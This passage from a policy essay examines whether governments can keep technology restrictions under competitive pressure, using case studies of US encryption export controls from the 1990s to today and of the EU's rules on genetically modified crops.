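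This is a sound reason to distrust the impression that nobody ever holds back. But we can't infer from it how common restraint is, because nobody has counted all the technologies that governments could have pursued. Many of Maas's cases also have little to do with unilateral restrictions. Treaties ended military weather control. Cost and danger ended the nuclear-powered aircraft, but a government that drops a project because it is too expensive has not resisted competitive pressure. Conflicts of interest among officials ended French hovertrains. English investors ignored mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them.

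Maas acknowledges that motives are hard to separate, and that only a few cases seem to reflect real concern about risk, treaty commitments, international standing or public pressure. He also says unilateral restraint was easier in the past when a technology took a long time to develop and earned nothing along the way, when a single institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. He considers these conditions absent or weaker in AI, which makes restraint less likely.

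### How many cases were unilateral and costly?

The research group AI Impacts has used a narrower definition. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases in which someone could have expected to gain substantially from a technology but held back out of concern about harm that would not directly affect them. The group's list, *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, contains three cases it has investigated and eleven it considers plausible but has not investigated.

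The largest temptation on the list is geoengineering, such as spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, estimates that it could bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year at about a thousandth of the cost. But no country has deployed it at scale, so no country has lost out to a rival that did. Vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers are a similar case. They might have brought Covid-19 vaccines forward by more than a month, but ethics boards and drug companies in many countries were reluctant to go ahead with them.

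AI Impacts marks only four of the fourteen cases as restricted in some countries but not others: nuclear power, genetically modified crops, fracking and various weapons. Treaties cover several of the weapons. The group has investigated only one of the four, nuclear power, and estimates that it is worth $1 billion to $10 billion a year, and 1,000 to 10,000 lives, to the countries that held back. Korzekwa's summary puts the cost to some countries higher, at tens of billions of dollars, so these figures are very rough.

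That leaves one case in fourteen in which a country clearly acted alone and demonstrably lost something by it. Much of that loss doesn't come from competition, because a country that burns coal instead of running reactors has dirtier air whether or not its neighbours run reactors. Competition adds to the loss if neighbours have cheaper electricity, which puts the country's industry at a disadvantage. Korzekwa also considers it unclear who could have captured the value in these cases, and calls this the biggest reason to doubt that they show strong resistance to temptation. If the benefits of nuclear power consist largely of better public health, no company has a reason to fight for all of them.

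The cases are more useful for understanding why a restriction might last. Technologies usually get cheaper as people build more of them. Nuclear power followed this pattern until about 1970, when regulation and public opposition slowed construction, and Korzekwa argues that engineers then lost the chance to learn how to build reactors cheaply and safely. A restriction can thus make a technology less attractive, which reduces the pressure for repeal. This works only if enough countries hold back, because rivals that keep building also keep learning, and the restricting country falls further behind.

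Korzekwa also points to regulators' incentives, since people blame them for approving something that goes wrong but rarely for refusing something that would have gone well. Swire, writing about environmental law, expected the opposite, that officials would notice a rule's costs more than its benefits. Both can be right about different officials. A governor who wants a factory thinks about the jobs a rule might drive away, while a safety inspector thinks about the accident she would be blamed for. A restriction probably has a better chance of lasting if officials like the inspector control it.

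Informal norms can be strong, but they may not last. A single respected dissenter can be enough to undo one, which is usually not true of a law. Climate scientists treated geoengineering research as close to taboo until 2006, when Paul Crutzen, an influential scientist in the field, published a paper on it. Within two years, the number of papers on the subject grew more than twentyfold.

### Where the two views part

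If restrictions usually last, most should outlive the first industry complaints by many years. Governments would repeal them mainly because of domestic events, such as an election or a change in public opinion, rather than because a rival had gained business. Market-access rules in large markets would be the most secure, and restrictions that other jurisdictions had copied would last longer than those that none had. Delayed rules would often still take effect. It would be evidence against this view if governments regularly dropped restrictions that their own voters still supported soon after firms or researchers had started to leave.

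The two views disagree on five main points:

- Foreign supply. People who expect restrictions to fall think that an export ban becomes pointless, and then politically impossible, once foreign firms sell the same thing. Their opponents reply that foreign versions may be worse or scarce, and that a government may keep a leaky control for security reasons. American controls on cryptography test this.
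- Control of the home market. A government that can keep out forbidden imports protects its own producers from being undercut. The dispute is over whether this is enough when trading partners object and the banned product is cheaper, as with genetically modified crops in Europe.
- Loss of talent. If scientists leave, or if voters believe that they will, a research limit may not last. But scientists also have families, laboratories and grants that tie them to a place, and some may find other money at home. The American limit on funding for embryonic stem cell research is the test.
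- A few permissive countries. A ban that most countries share might unravel as soon as one of them breaks ranks, or it might hold because the others still disapprove. Bans on human cloning and heritable genome editing show which is closer to the truth.
- The cost of going back. Rising costs should lead a government to abandon a restriction, unless it has already closed the plants and lost the workers it would need. Germany and Belgium both decided to give up nuclear power, and both later faced an energy crisis, but only Belgium repealed its phaseout.

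## Can foreign suppliers defeat an export ban? Cryptography

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. For most of the 1990s, an American company could sell strong encryption to anyone in the United States but usually needed the government's permission to sell it abroad. Foreign firms sold it too, and in January 2000 the government gave up most of its controls. Foreign supply may have helped defeat the ban, but the ban had by then lasted about half a century and survived for years after foreign products came onto the market, and part of it is still law.

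### How the controls worked

The United States had two systems of export control. The State Department licensed munitions, and the Commerce Department licensed "dual-use" goods, which have both military and civilian uses. After the Second World War governments and armies were almost the only buyers of encryption, so officials treated nearly all of it as a munition. An exporter needed a licence for each sale, which named the product and the customer. Diffie and Landau (2000), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, explain why this hardly suited ordinary business. Approval could take weeks or months, and a company that sold through resellers often didn't know who the final customer was. (Both of them worked for Sun Microsystems, a computer company with an interest in looser rules.)

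The National Research Council's *Export Controls* (1996), a chapter of a study Congress ordered, compared the two systems. They differed most in how much freedom they gave officials to refuse exports.

| | Munitions (State Department) | Dual-use goods (Commerce Department) |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit for a decision | None | 120 days |
| Grounds for refusal | Very general, such as the national interest | Specific, such as a high risk of diversion to a banned country |
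| Comparable foreign products | Officials may ignore them | Officials must consider them |
| Review by a judge | No | Yes |

The State Department could therefore refuse a sale even if the customer could buy an equivalent product from a foreign firm. It made exceptions for banking products and for products that only checked a user's identity, and it usually let American companies equip their own foreign subsidiaries. For mass-market software, the limit was based on key length.

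A key is a string of bits, each either 0 or 1, so each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. If the encryption method has no other weakness, an attacker has to try the keys one after another. A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ possible values, or about 1.1 trillion. A 56-bit key is 16 bits longer, so trying every value takes 2¹⁶, or 65,536, times as much work.

In January 1996 a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology broke a message encrypted with a 40-bit key in eight days on a single $83,000 graphics computer. That computer would have needed about 15 days to try every 40-bit key and about 2,700 years to try every 56-bit key. But an attacker can use faster machines or many machines at once. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* reports that someone broke a 40-bit key in three and a half hours in January 1997, and that 56-bit encryption was broken later that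 year.

### Weaker products at home

No law limited the encryption that Americans could use at home. In the 1970s, when academics and companies began to publish serious work on encryption, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, hoped for legal limits on research. But an expert committee proposed only that researchers voluntarily show the agency their papers. Export controls turned out to be a much better way to influence which encryption Americans used.

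American computer companies made about half of their sales abroad. A company could write one version of a program with strong encryption for the home market and another with weak encryption for export, and the extra programming was fairly cheap. Marketing and supporting two versions cost much more, according to the National Research Council, and the two still had to work together. Selling a stronger version at home also showed foreign customers that theirs was worse. Many companies therefore sold the weak version everywhere.

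Netscape did make two versions of its browser. It sold one with strong encryption in American shops, but the version it offered for download had weak encryption because people abroad could download it too. Most Americans chose the download because it was more convenient. Microsoft shipped Windows NT 4, an operating system for businesses, with 40-bit encryption worldwide. American customers could replace the encryption module with a stronger one, but the Council expected many not to.

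The Brussels effect depends on the same reluctance to make two versions of a product. Here the strictest rule applied to exports, so it spread back to the home market. Officials understood this, and the Council listed influence over commercial encryption as one of the two main purposes of the controls, alongside delaying the spread of strong encryption. But the effect on the home market also gave American users a reason to oppose a rule that was supposed to affect only foreigners.

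### Why the controls worked for forty years

Diffie and Landau judge that the controls succeeded for about forty of their fifty years. In 1950 the controls cost American companies little, because those companies had few foreign customers to lose. The United States accounted for slightly more than half of the world economy just after World War II. It also coordinated its controls with most of western Europe, Japan, Australia and New Zealand through a committee called CoCom, so many potential foreign suppliers faced controls of their own.

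Encryption devices were also easier to stop at a border than encryption software, which anyone can copy perfectly and send down a telephone line. (The difference matters again for American export controls on AI chips.)

By the mid-1990s most of these conditions had weakened, but the Council concluded that the controls had slowed the use of encryption worldwide. More than half of the world's information technology sales came from the United States, and very few foreign companies offered encryption built into everyday programs. People use built-in encryption much more than a separate program they have to find, install and learn.

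The controls succeeded only by a modest standard, though. Major powers made their own encryption, and American export rules could not stop them. Most Americans did not encrypt their messages either, so the Council thought that low use abroad was probably due partly to a lack of interest and partly to the controls. Once companies sought to do business over the internet, a growing number of foreign customers wanted encryption that American firms could not sell them.

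### The retreat, 1992 to 2000

In 1992 the NSA and the Commerce Department agreed with RSA Data Security, a leading maker of encryption software, to give quick export approval to products that used either of two RSA methods with keys of up to 40 bits. The National Research Council could find no technical basis for the 40-bit limit and thought it was probably a political compromise.

The deal probably pleased neither side. A personal computer of the time could break a message encrypted with a 40-bit key in about a month, which made the encryption useless for anything that had to stay secret for long. But Diffie and Landau explain that even weak encryption would hamper the NSA if enough people used it. Interception equipment has a fraction of a second to determine whether a message is worth recording, and it can't do this if the message is encrypted.

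In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which would give people strong encryption while still letting the government listen in. The chip used an 80-bit key, and two federal agencies would each hold part of a spare copy, which police could obtain with a court order, an arrangement called key escrow. The administration adopted the chip for some of its own telephones and hoped industry would follow, but few buyers wanted it. Companies particularly disliked government agencies holding the keys, and they expected foreign customers to refuse a product that American officials could unlock.

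The National Research Council's full study, published in 1996, concluded that the advantages of widespread encryption outweighed the disadvantages. It recommended that the government relax export controls progressively without eliminating them, and allow easy export of products using the Data Encryption Standard (DES), the government's 56-bit standard from 1977. Critics of the controls had expected the panel to back the administration, because thirteen of its sixteen experts had received security clearances and many were former officials.

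That October Vice President Al Gore offered to let companies export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to develop "key recovery", a revised form of escrow in which a trusted private company could hold the spare key. Licences would last six months at a time, and companies that made no progress could lose them. More than fifty companies eventually joined an alliance to work on key recovery, though some may have joined mainly to get the export licences.

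In November 1996 President Clinton moved control of commercial encryption exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department. Commerce normally had to consider whether comparable products were available abroad, but Clinton's order exempted encryption from that requirement on the grounds that exports could harm national security even when they were. The order is quoted in the *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) of the Bureau of Export Administration, the Commerce Department agency that issued the licences. Officials could still consider foreign availability if they wished, but it gave exporters no legal right to a licence, so foreign competition could influence the controls only through politics.

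Key recovery needed support from other governments, and most withheld it. In 1997 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, declined to endorse key escrow, and the European Commission rejected it. In September 1998 the administration let companies export 56-bit products without any promise of key recovery. Diffie and Landau write that by then customers around the world expected 128 bits.

The administration also tried to get competing countries to restrict their exports. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a looser group of 33 countries, had replaced CoCom after the Cold War. Its rules had let members export mass-market encryption software with keys of any length. In December 1998 the United States persuaded the other members to restrict such software if its keys were longer than 64 bits. This common rule was weak, though, because each country still reviewed its own exports and decided how strict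 to be.

European support soon faded as well. In April 1999 a report for the European Parliament described ECHELON, an interception network that was run mainly by the United States and Britain and targeted major commercial communication channels. Diffie and Landau say this united European governments that had previously disagreed about encryption, because they all now wanted protection from American eavesdropping.

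The Security and Freedom Through Encryption (SAFE) bill, which would have loosened the controls by law, was sponsored by 257 of the 435 members of the House of Representatives. That was a majority, but short of the 290 votes needed to override a presidential veto. Five committees each approved a different version, and two of those versions would have strengthened the president's power to restrict exports. The bill was still before the House when Gore announced on 16 September 1999 that the administration would loosen the controls itself. By doing so, the administration avoided a law that would have limited its freedom to tighten them again.

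The new rules took effect on 14 January 2000. After a technical review, a company could export encryption of any key length to any non-government customer, except in seven countries that the US government accused of supporting terrorism. It could also sell "retail" products, such as ordinary consumer software, to foreign governments, but equipment for protecting large communications networks did not count as retail. Diffie and Landau call this a clever compromise, because those networks are the main target of American interception.

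### Matching the European Union

In June 2000, a few months after the new rules came out, EU governments went further and announced that they would end controls on encryption exports within the EU and to close partners, including the United States and Japan. On 17 July the Clinton administration announced that American companies could export encryption to the EU's fifteen members and eight other countries without a licence and without waiting for a review to finish.

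William Reinsch, the official in charge of the controls, told a conference that the United States would loosen its rules again if the EU did. *New Encryption Export Regulations May Be Changed Again Soon*, a June 2000 client note from the law firm WilmerHale, called this a significant shift because officials had previously insisted that foreign governments' decisions would not drive American policy. The Bureau of Export Administration later said it made the July rule change to coordinate with the EU's new rules.

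This is much better evidence of competitive pressure than the order of events in the earlier retreat, because the American government said in advance that it would respond to a rival's decision and did so within weeks. But the United States and its main industrial partners kept their controls on exports to the rest of the world, so the response didn't set off a race to the bottom.

### How strong was the foreign competition?

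In June 1993 the Software Publishers Association, an American industry group, counted 143 foreign encryption products and 133 American ones. At least 48 of the foreign products used DES, which American companies could not freely export. In a longer-running survey, Trusted Information Systems, an American security company, had found 656 foreign products in 29 countries by December 1997.

*Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) updated that survey and raised the total to 805 products in 35 countries. At least 167 of them, about a fifth, used methods stronger than DES. The researchers posted requests on mailing lists and searched trade magazines, buyers' guides and the web. They judged foreign products to be about as good as American ones on average.

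Americans for Computer Privacy, a coalition that lobbied against the controls and included Microsoft, paid part of the cost. Balenson worked for Network Associates, which sold encryption software and also had an interest in the result. The list could still be accurate, and anyone who doubted an entry could look for the product. But it includes only what the researchers could find, so some of the increase probably came from better searching. The count also doesn't measure how many people bought the products.

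The quality of the products is harder to check. In 1996 the National Research Council noted that Trusted Information Systems had brochures for the more than 800 products then in its survey but had obtained fewer than 10% of them. The Council read some of the foreign brochures and manuals and found serious flaws. One British product accepted a single-character key, and an Israeli one came with a "super-password" supplied by the manufacturer. The Council had no reason to think similar American products were better.

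Foreign products did not have to be better to take business from American firms. A 1996 study by the Commerce Department and the NSA, which Hoffman and colleagues summarise, found that customers could not judge the real strength of encryption and sometimes chose a foreign product because it was labelled as using a stronger method. The study also found that American software still dominated world markets.

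Brokat, a German company founded in 1994, is the best example of a foreign firm that gained from the controls. It entered internet banking by offering German banks stronger encryption than they could get in Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers. By 1998 it had 250 employees and half of the European market for internet banking software, according to a committee that advised the American government and included industry representatives. Encryption brought in no more than 10% of its revenue, so the controls had helped a rival enter a much larger market than the one they covered.

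Foreign firms could also add strong encryption to American products. Baltimore Technologies, a company based in Ireland and Britain, sold a program that routed web traffic from browsers with only 40-bit encryption through its own 128-bit software. The lack of foreign programs with built-in encryption therefore protected the controls less than it first seemed to.

We don't know how much business American companies lost overall. In 1998 the Economic Strategy Institute, a Washington think tank, forecast that the controls would cost the American economy between $35 billion and $96 billion by 2002. The government loosened the rules before then, so we can't check the forecast. The range is also wide and includes indirect effects, such as slower growth in industries that depended on encryption.

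### Why the government gave way

In *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, Jarvis and Martin investigated why the administration abandoned key escrow. They requested interviews with 55 former officials, executives, campaigners and academics. Just over 20% agreed to take part, and the article names eleven people. Most of them thought the main reason was industry's fear of losing foreign sales. Bruce McConnell, who co-chaired the administration's committee on encryption, called industry "the strongest voice and the biggest factor". Only Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, disagreed about industry's influence, giving more weight to court rulings and public anger about privacy.

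The interviews took place in 2021, more than twenty years after the events, and at least two of the eleven people interviewed had worked for the industry side. The interviews explain the end of key escrow better than the end of the export controls. Jarvis and Martin date the end of escrow to around late 1997, but the strictest limits on key length lasted about two years longer. Companies had been warning about foreign sales since at least 1993, so the warnings alone can't explain why the government relaxed the limits in 1999.

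Stewart Baker, a former chief lawyer of the NSA, agreed that industry's argument was powerful but said "nobody looked too closely" at it. He thought companies might have been able to sell key escrow abroad, for example by letting Turkish courts control the keys to products sold in Turkey. No company wanted to try, and nobody would have believed the NSA if it had said the idea would sell. Officials may give way to competition because they believe it is real, even if it isn't, as Swire argued about environmental rules.

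Reinsch gave Jarvis and Martin another reason, which had little to do with profits. If foreigners were going to buy encryption anyway, he said, it was better for them to buy an American product than an Israeli, Russian or French one that the government knew nothing about. Foreign supply could therefore make security an argument against a ban, because pushing customers towards unfamiliar products might leave the NSA knowing less about the encryption it had to break.

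Diffie and Landau put more weight on technology, the courts and military purchasing. The internet created demand for encryption and made it easy to send programs abroad. More programmers were also publishing open-source software, whose code anyone can read and change. Export controls were designed for programs with a manufacturer whom officials could hold responsible, but volunteers in many countries might write an open-source program together. If an American removed the encryption before publishing the code, a foreign programmer could easily put it back.

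The best-known free program was Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), which Philip Zimmermann wrote to encrypt email. It soon spread abroad, and the US Customs Service began a formal investigation in 1993. Prosecutors dropped the case in 1996. MIT Press printed the program's code as a book in a typeface that computers could easily scan, and the government did not object. In 1998 Network Associates, which by then owned Zimmermann's company, announced that a Swiss firm had rebuilt the program from a book. A Dutch firm sold the result under the PGP name.

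PGP showed that encryption could spread despite the controls, but it probably did not alarm officials much. Several of Jarvis and Martin's interviewees remembered it as far too difficult for most people to use. Baker said the NSA expected small developers to make mistakes that it could exploit, and would have been content if companies with more than $10 million in annual revenue had stayed out of encryption, even if smaller ones had not. The internet and open-source code therefore better explain why the controls became hard to enforce than why officials stopped wanting them.

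Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, brought the most important court case. He had noticed that the government let people export hash functions, which check whether data has changed, but not encryption. He wrote a short program that turned a hash function into an encryption method, then failed for several years to get permission to export it. He sued in 1995, and a federal judge in California ruled the following year that source code was speech protected by the First Amendment. In another case, a judge in Washington ruled against Phil Karn, who wanted to export a disk containing code from a book that was already on sale abroad.

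According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, an appeals court upheld Bernstein's victory in May 1999, four months before Gore's announcement. The court later withdrew its opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the new rules came first and the rehearing never took place. McConnell told Jarvis and Martin that papers for senior officials had never treated the court cases as important. But he left the encryption committee in 1997, so he may not have known how the cases affected decisions in 1999.

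The case plausibly explains why the January 2000 rules gave published source code special treatment. It explains less about the other changes in the rules, because it did not give Microsoft a right to sell finished programs abroad.

Diffie and Landau also argue that the armed forces wanted to save money by buying commercial software. Companies would put strong encryption into that software only if they could export it. This gave the military a reason to support looser export rules, but there is little sign that it did. The Defense Department still opposed the SAFE bill in 1999.

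Diffie and Landau's remarks on politics better explain the timing. The administration had publicly defended its policy by citing terrorists, drug dealers and paedophiles, so its proposals gradually came to suit the police rather than the intelligence agencies, which then defended them less strongly. Gore was also running for president in 1999 and needed Silicon Valley's support. Industry's fear of losing foreign sales still best explains the pressure on the government, which probably gave way when it did because of the SAFE bill and the coming election.

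### What survived

The government narrowed its controls but never repealed them. In fiscal year 2000 it handled 1,094 licence applications for encryption, 37% fewer than the year before. It approved 842, worth about $1.9 billion, refused nine, worth about $3 million, and returned the rest without a decision. Companies may not have applied for sales they expected officials to refuse, so the few refusals don't show that the remaining controls had no effect. The Bureau of Export Administration maintained that the controls could still be very effective, because a small group of companies supplied much of the world's encryption.

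Later changes were smaller. *Encryption Simplification* (2008), a rule from the renamed export agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, deleted the special exemption for key-recovery products as obsolete. In September 2016 the bureau stopped requiring individual licences for sales to "less sensitive" government customers in most of the world.

The current rules are in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Encryption commodities, software, and technology (ENC)*, last updated in February 2025. A company can classify most ordinary products itself, though it may have to send the government a report. It must submit more sensitive products for a review that normally takes 30 days, and report most foreign sales of them twice a year. These products include powerful network equipment, unpublished source code and products customised for governments, according to the bureau's guide for exporters,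 *License Exception ENC*. Some sales to foreign governments still need a licence, and the exemption from licensing does not cover embargoed countries.

An office at Fort Meade, where the NSA has its headquarters, reviews the requests and reports. The government can no longer keep strong encryption from ordinary foreign customers, but it still learns a good deal about what American companies make and who buys the most sensitive products.

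## Can a closed home market protect a restriction? Genetically modified crops

The EU's rules on genetically modified crops apply to its own market, so American seed companies and Brazilian soya exporters have to follow them just as European firms do. American cryptography controls, by contrast, applied to sales abroad, where foreign firms were free to compete. The EU adopted its first rules on modified crops in 1990 and has kept them while farmers elsewhere planted these crops on a huge scale. In 2026 it loosened the rules, but only for some plants made with newer methods.

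Most modified crops are transgenic, meaning that they carry genes from another species. MON810 maize, for instance, has a bacterial gene that makes it produce a protein poisonous to certain caterpillars. Many other modified crops survive a weedkiller, so a farmer can spray a whole field and kill only the weeds. Critics fear that such crops could harm useful insects, spread their genes to wild plants or give a few companies control over seed.

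### Separate permits for growing and importing

A company must get a modified crop authorised before anyone can sell it in the EU. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) assesses the risks, the European Commission drafts a decision, and the member states vote on the draft. They need a qualified majority to approve or reject it, which depends on the countries' populations as well as their number. If neither side has a qualified majority, the Commission can decide by itself. *Biosafety regulatory frameworks in Kenya, Nigeria, Uganda and Sweden* traces this system from the 1990 directive, which left much of the work to national authorities, to the more centralised laws of 2001 and 2003.

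A company can apply to import a genetically modified crop into the EU for food and animal feed, or to have farmers grow it there as well. Most permits cover only imports. In December 2025, the EU authorised one modified maize and renewed permits for three other crops, according to the European Commission's *Commission authorises and renews use of four safe genetically modified crops* (2025). These permits allow all four crops to be imported but not grown in the EU.

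Food must have a label if more than 0.9% of an ingredient comes from a modified crop, and firms must keep records that let inspectors trace the food. But meat, milk and eggs from animals that ate modified feed need no label, so shoppers can avoid modified maize flour but can't tell whether a chicken ate modified feed.

### The halt in approvals and the trade dispute

In October 1998 the EU granted a permit for growing a modified crop, and then it stopped granting them. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg said they would block new approvals until the EU had stricter rules on labelling and tracing. The five governments and their allies had enough votes to prevent a majority, and the Commission stopped advancing applications, so approvals halted without a new law.

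The United States, Canada and Argentina, which all exported modified crops, complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in May 2003. In September 2006 a WTO panel ruled that the halt had caused "undue delay" and that six countries had banned particular crops without a proper risk assessment. The panel didn't decide whether modified food was safe, or whether the EU could require approval before sale. The EU could therefore comply by handling applications faster, without changing its laws.

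Approvals had resumed in May 2004, when the Commission allowed imports of a modified sweetcorn as food, a month after the new labelling and tracing rules took effect. The WTO complaint may have hurried the Commission, but the five governments had also got the rules they had asked for. Canada settled the dispute in 2009 and Argentina in 2010. The United States kept the option of retaliating with tariffs but didn't use it.

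*When Cooperation Fails* (2009), by the political scientist Mark Pollack and the law professor Gregory Shaffer, found that law and business practice in the United States and Europe had changed strikingly little under international pressure. Each side had built its institutions around its own approach and took the argument to whichever international forum seemed likelier to agree. The Americans preferred the WTO, while the Europeans preferred the Cartagena Protocol, a treaty that lets countries refuse modified organisms as a precaution.

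### National bans on growing

After 2004 the Commission regularly approved imports, but it hardly ever approved a crop for growing. The American seed company Pioneer had applied in 2001 for permission to grow a maize called 1507 in the EU. In February 2014, 19 of the 28 governments opposed approval and only five supported it. Because large countries have more votes, the 19 did not have a qualified majority. The Commission could therefore have approved the maize, but it never did.

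A 2015 directive then let each government ban the growing of an authorised crop for reasons other than risk, such as farm policy or land use. Its supporters hoped that governments able to ban a crop at home would stop blocking it for everyone else. Nineteen member states asked to exclude all or part of their territory from the permit for MON810, according to the *Note d’appui scientifique et technique* (2026) from Anses, the French food safety agency.

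The second half of the bargain never happened. *Genetically Modified and Gene-Edited Organisms* confirms that MON810 is still the only modified crop that farmers may grow in the EU. Its original permit dates from April 1998. The 2015 directive therefore made the restriction on growing more secure, because member states no longer had to persuade EFSA that a crop was dangerous in order to ban it.

### How much Europe gave up

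European farmers grew about 70,300 hectares of MON810 in 2024, nearly all of it in Spain and the rest in Portugal, according to Anses. Worldwide, modified crops covered a record 216 million hectares in 2025, 5.3 million more than in 2024, according to AgriBusiness Global's *AgbioInvestor Updates GM Monitor with 2025 Global GM Crop Data*. Europe's share in 2024 was therefore about one hectare in every 3,000. In countries that grow the main modified crops, modified varieties generally cover 90% or more of the area planted with those crops, according to *ＧＭ農作物の栽培面積の推移*, a summary by Japan's agriculture ministry.

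Research shrank soon after approvals stopped. Applications for field trials in the EU fell from 254 in 1998 to 61 in 2001, while the United States had between 900 and 1,100 a year. These figures come from *Europe sees sharp decline in GMO research*, a *Nature Biotechnology* news item copied by the campaign group GMWatch. Two-thirds of the large companies that the Commission's researchers surveyed had cancelled at least one project, and respondents cited the unclear legal situation. Times Higher Education's *Putting GM trials back on the table* reported that the number of research projects had fallen by around 80% since 1998.

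The number of trials in the EU never came close to American levels again. Companies and universities submitted over 100 trial applications in 2009 and 41 in the first months of 2012, 30 of them from Spain, according to WATTAgNet's *EU researching fewer new genetically modified plants* (2012). *Transgenic Potatoes for Potato Cyst Nematode Control Can Replace Pesticide Use*, on a British trial, criticizes EU law for requiring almost as much paperwork for a small experiment as for a large one just before a product goes on sale.

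The best-known departure was BASF's. In January 2012 the German chemical company announced that it would move its plant science headquarters from Limburgerhof, Germany, to North Carolina and stop developing crops meant only for Europe. Chemistry World's *German chemical giant moves its transgenic plant operations from Europe* reported an expected loss of 140 European jobs. A year later the company gave up its remaining European applications for modified potatoes (BASF, 2013).

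BASF's move to the Americas is a very clear case of the kind of exit that some people expect to weaken restrictions, but the EU did not loosen its rules to win the company back. Looser rules might not have been enough. Grainews' *BASF to focus plant biotech work on Americas* (2012) reports that board member Stefan Marcinowski blamed "a lack of acceptance" among most consumers, farmers and politicians. BASF also described the Americas as the division's main markets, and its plant scientists had worked in North Carolina since 1998, so the company was moving towards its customers as well as away from a regulator.

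### Imported feed

European livestock farmers need far more protein-rich feed than Europe grows. The European Commission estimates that the EU imports 94% of its soya protein, mostly from Brazil, Argentina and the United States. The feed industry estimates these imports at about 33 million tonnes of soybeans and soya products a year, according to UkrAgroConsult's *EU calls for reducing dependence on imported soybean supplies*. The official figures don't separate genetically modified soya from unmodified soya, but most of the imports must be modified, because those three countries grow little unmodified soya.

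Without these imports, the restriction would have faced much stronger opposition. Livestock and the crops grown to feed it make up 59% of the value of EU farm output, according to the European Commission's *Action Plan for resilience, strategic autonomy and sustainability* (2026). The plan says that replacing high-protein feed with what Europe grows more easily would be very difficult, partly because of the land required. A ban on genetically modified imports would have raised costs for pig and poultry farmers in particular, while their foreign competitors kept buying cheap soya.

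A Danish pig farmer can buy much the same soya as a Brazilian one, so the ban on growing modified crops costs her very little and she has no strong reason to fight it. The ban does hurt farmers who would plant modified crops themselves, but a large share of those with the most to gain from MON810 are in Spain, where they are allowed to plant it. The lack of a label on meat also helps the ban last, because supermarkets can sell pork from pigs that ate modified soya without putting off customers who would refuse modified food.

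Two episodes suggest that feed did have this effect. In 2009 European ports turned away shipments of American soya because they contained traces of modified maize that the EU had not yet approved. Feed companies warned of shortages, which threatened livestock farmers directly, and in 2011 the EU agreed to tolerate up to 0.1% of such material in feed, though not in food.

In 2015 European politicians voted to let each country ban the growing of modified crops. The same year, the Commission proposed letting countries ban the use of modified food and feed as well. The European Parliament rejected that proposal by 577 votes to 75, after farm groups and feed companies had warned about supplies and new barriers inside the single market.

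The Commission calculates that foreign farmers use about 13 million hectares to grow the soya that Europe imports, more than 180 times the area on which Europeans grow modified maize. Europe has kept modified crops out of most of its own fields but buys large amounts of them from abroad. If the rules were meant to protect European farmland from modified plants, they have worked, but they have not kept modified crops out of the European food supply.

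### Why the rules lasted

Cheap feed explains why livestock farmers tolerated the restriction, but not why so many other people wanted it or why nobody managed to repeal it.

The political scientist Thomas Bernauer, in *Genes, Trade, and Regulation* (2003), attributed Europe's restrictions in large part to consumers and the supermarkets and food manufacturers that served them. In the late 1990s, soon after the mad cow disease scandal, environmental groups campaigned against genetically modified food. Supermarkets and food manufacturers had brands to protect and gained little from a crop whose main advantage was easier farming, so many removed modified ingredients from their products. This split the industry, and biotechnology firms had to argue for the technology without retailers' support. In the United States, farmers, food companies and biotechnology firms mostly stayed on the same side.

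If Bernauer is right, repealing the rules would have done little for biotechnology firms in the 2000s, because shops would still have refused to stock modified food. In a report republished by the advocacy site Genetic Literacy Project (*USDA*, 2021), the US agriculture department blames the hostility of European consumers on "consistent fear mongering" by campaigners. The department represents a major exporter of modified grain, but even it says that consumers, activists and difficult marketing conditions, as well as the law, keep modified crops out.

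Consumer opinion can't be the whole explanation, though. *The more favorable attitude of the citizens toward GMOs* argues that Europeans have become more open to modified crops and that the EU should update its rules accordingly, but the rules for transgenic crops have stayed the same.

Farm subsidies may also have reduced the pressure. EU farmers receive large payments that depend little on how much they harvest, so they lose less than American farmers would by going without a technology that protects yields. But subsidised farmers have wanted modified crops when the crops solved a problem. Spanish farmers plant MON810 where the corn borer, a caterpillar that tunnels through maize stalks, does a lot of damage. French farmers planted about 22,000 hectares of it in 2007, before their government banned it. Subsidies probably made the restriction easier to bear, but they explain little about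 why governments wanted it.

EU governments could rarely muster a qualified majority for or against a crop, so the existing position tended to continue. Bernauer adds that strict countries could push for tighter common rules by imposing their own bans under a safeguard clause. Other governments then had to choose between stricter rules for everyone and a divided market. But the voting procedure was much the same for importing and growing crops, so it can't explain why the Commission approved dozens for import and almost none for growing. Livestock farmers and feed companies supported imports, while growing had no comparable lobby.

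The EU's rules hurt European firms as well as foreign ones. Monsanto, the company behind MON810, was American, but BASF and Bayer were German, and Bayer bought Monsanto in 2018. If the EU had kept the rules mainly because the losses fell on foreign firms, it should have become friendlier to transgenic crops once a German company owned the world's best-known maker of them, and it didn't.

Retailers' refusal and imported feed seem to me the most convincing explanations taken together.

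 Shops left biotechnology firms with few European buyers for modified food, and imports left livestock farmers with little to complain about.

### How exporters adapted

European rules also influenced what farmers planted elsewhere. For more than a decade, Argentina generally let its farmers grow a new modified soya or maize only after the EU had approved it for import, because it did not want to lose European buyers. Canada withdrew a modified flax in 2001 at the request of its growers, who sold most of their crop to Europe. In 2004 Monsanto shelved a modified wheat after North American farmers warned that customers in Europe and Japan would refuse it.

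These cases resemble the Brussels effect, but they depended on how hard it was to keep modified and unmodified crops apart. Grain from many farms mixes in the same silos and ships, so a few growers of modified flax could make all the others lose their European sales. The effect was much weaker for soya because the EU accepted modified soya as feed. Exporters only had to wait for approval of each variety and could then grow as much as they liked.

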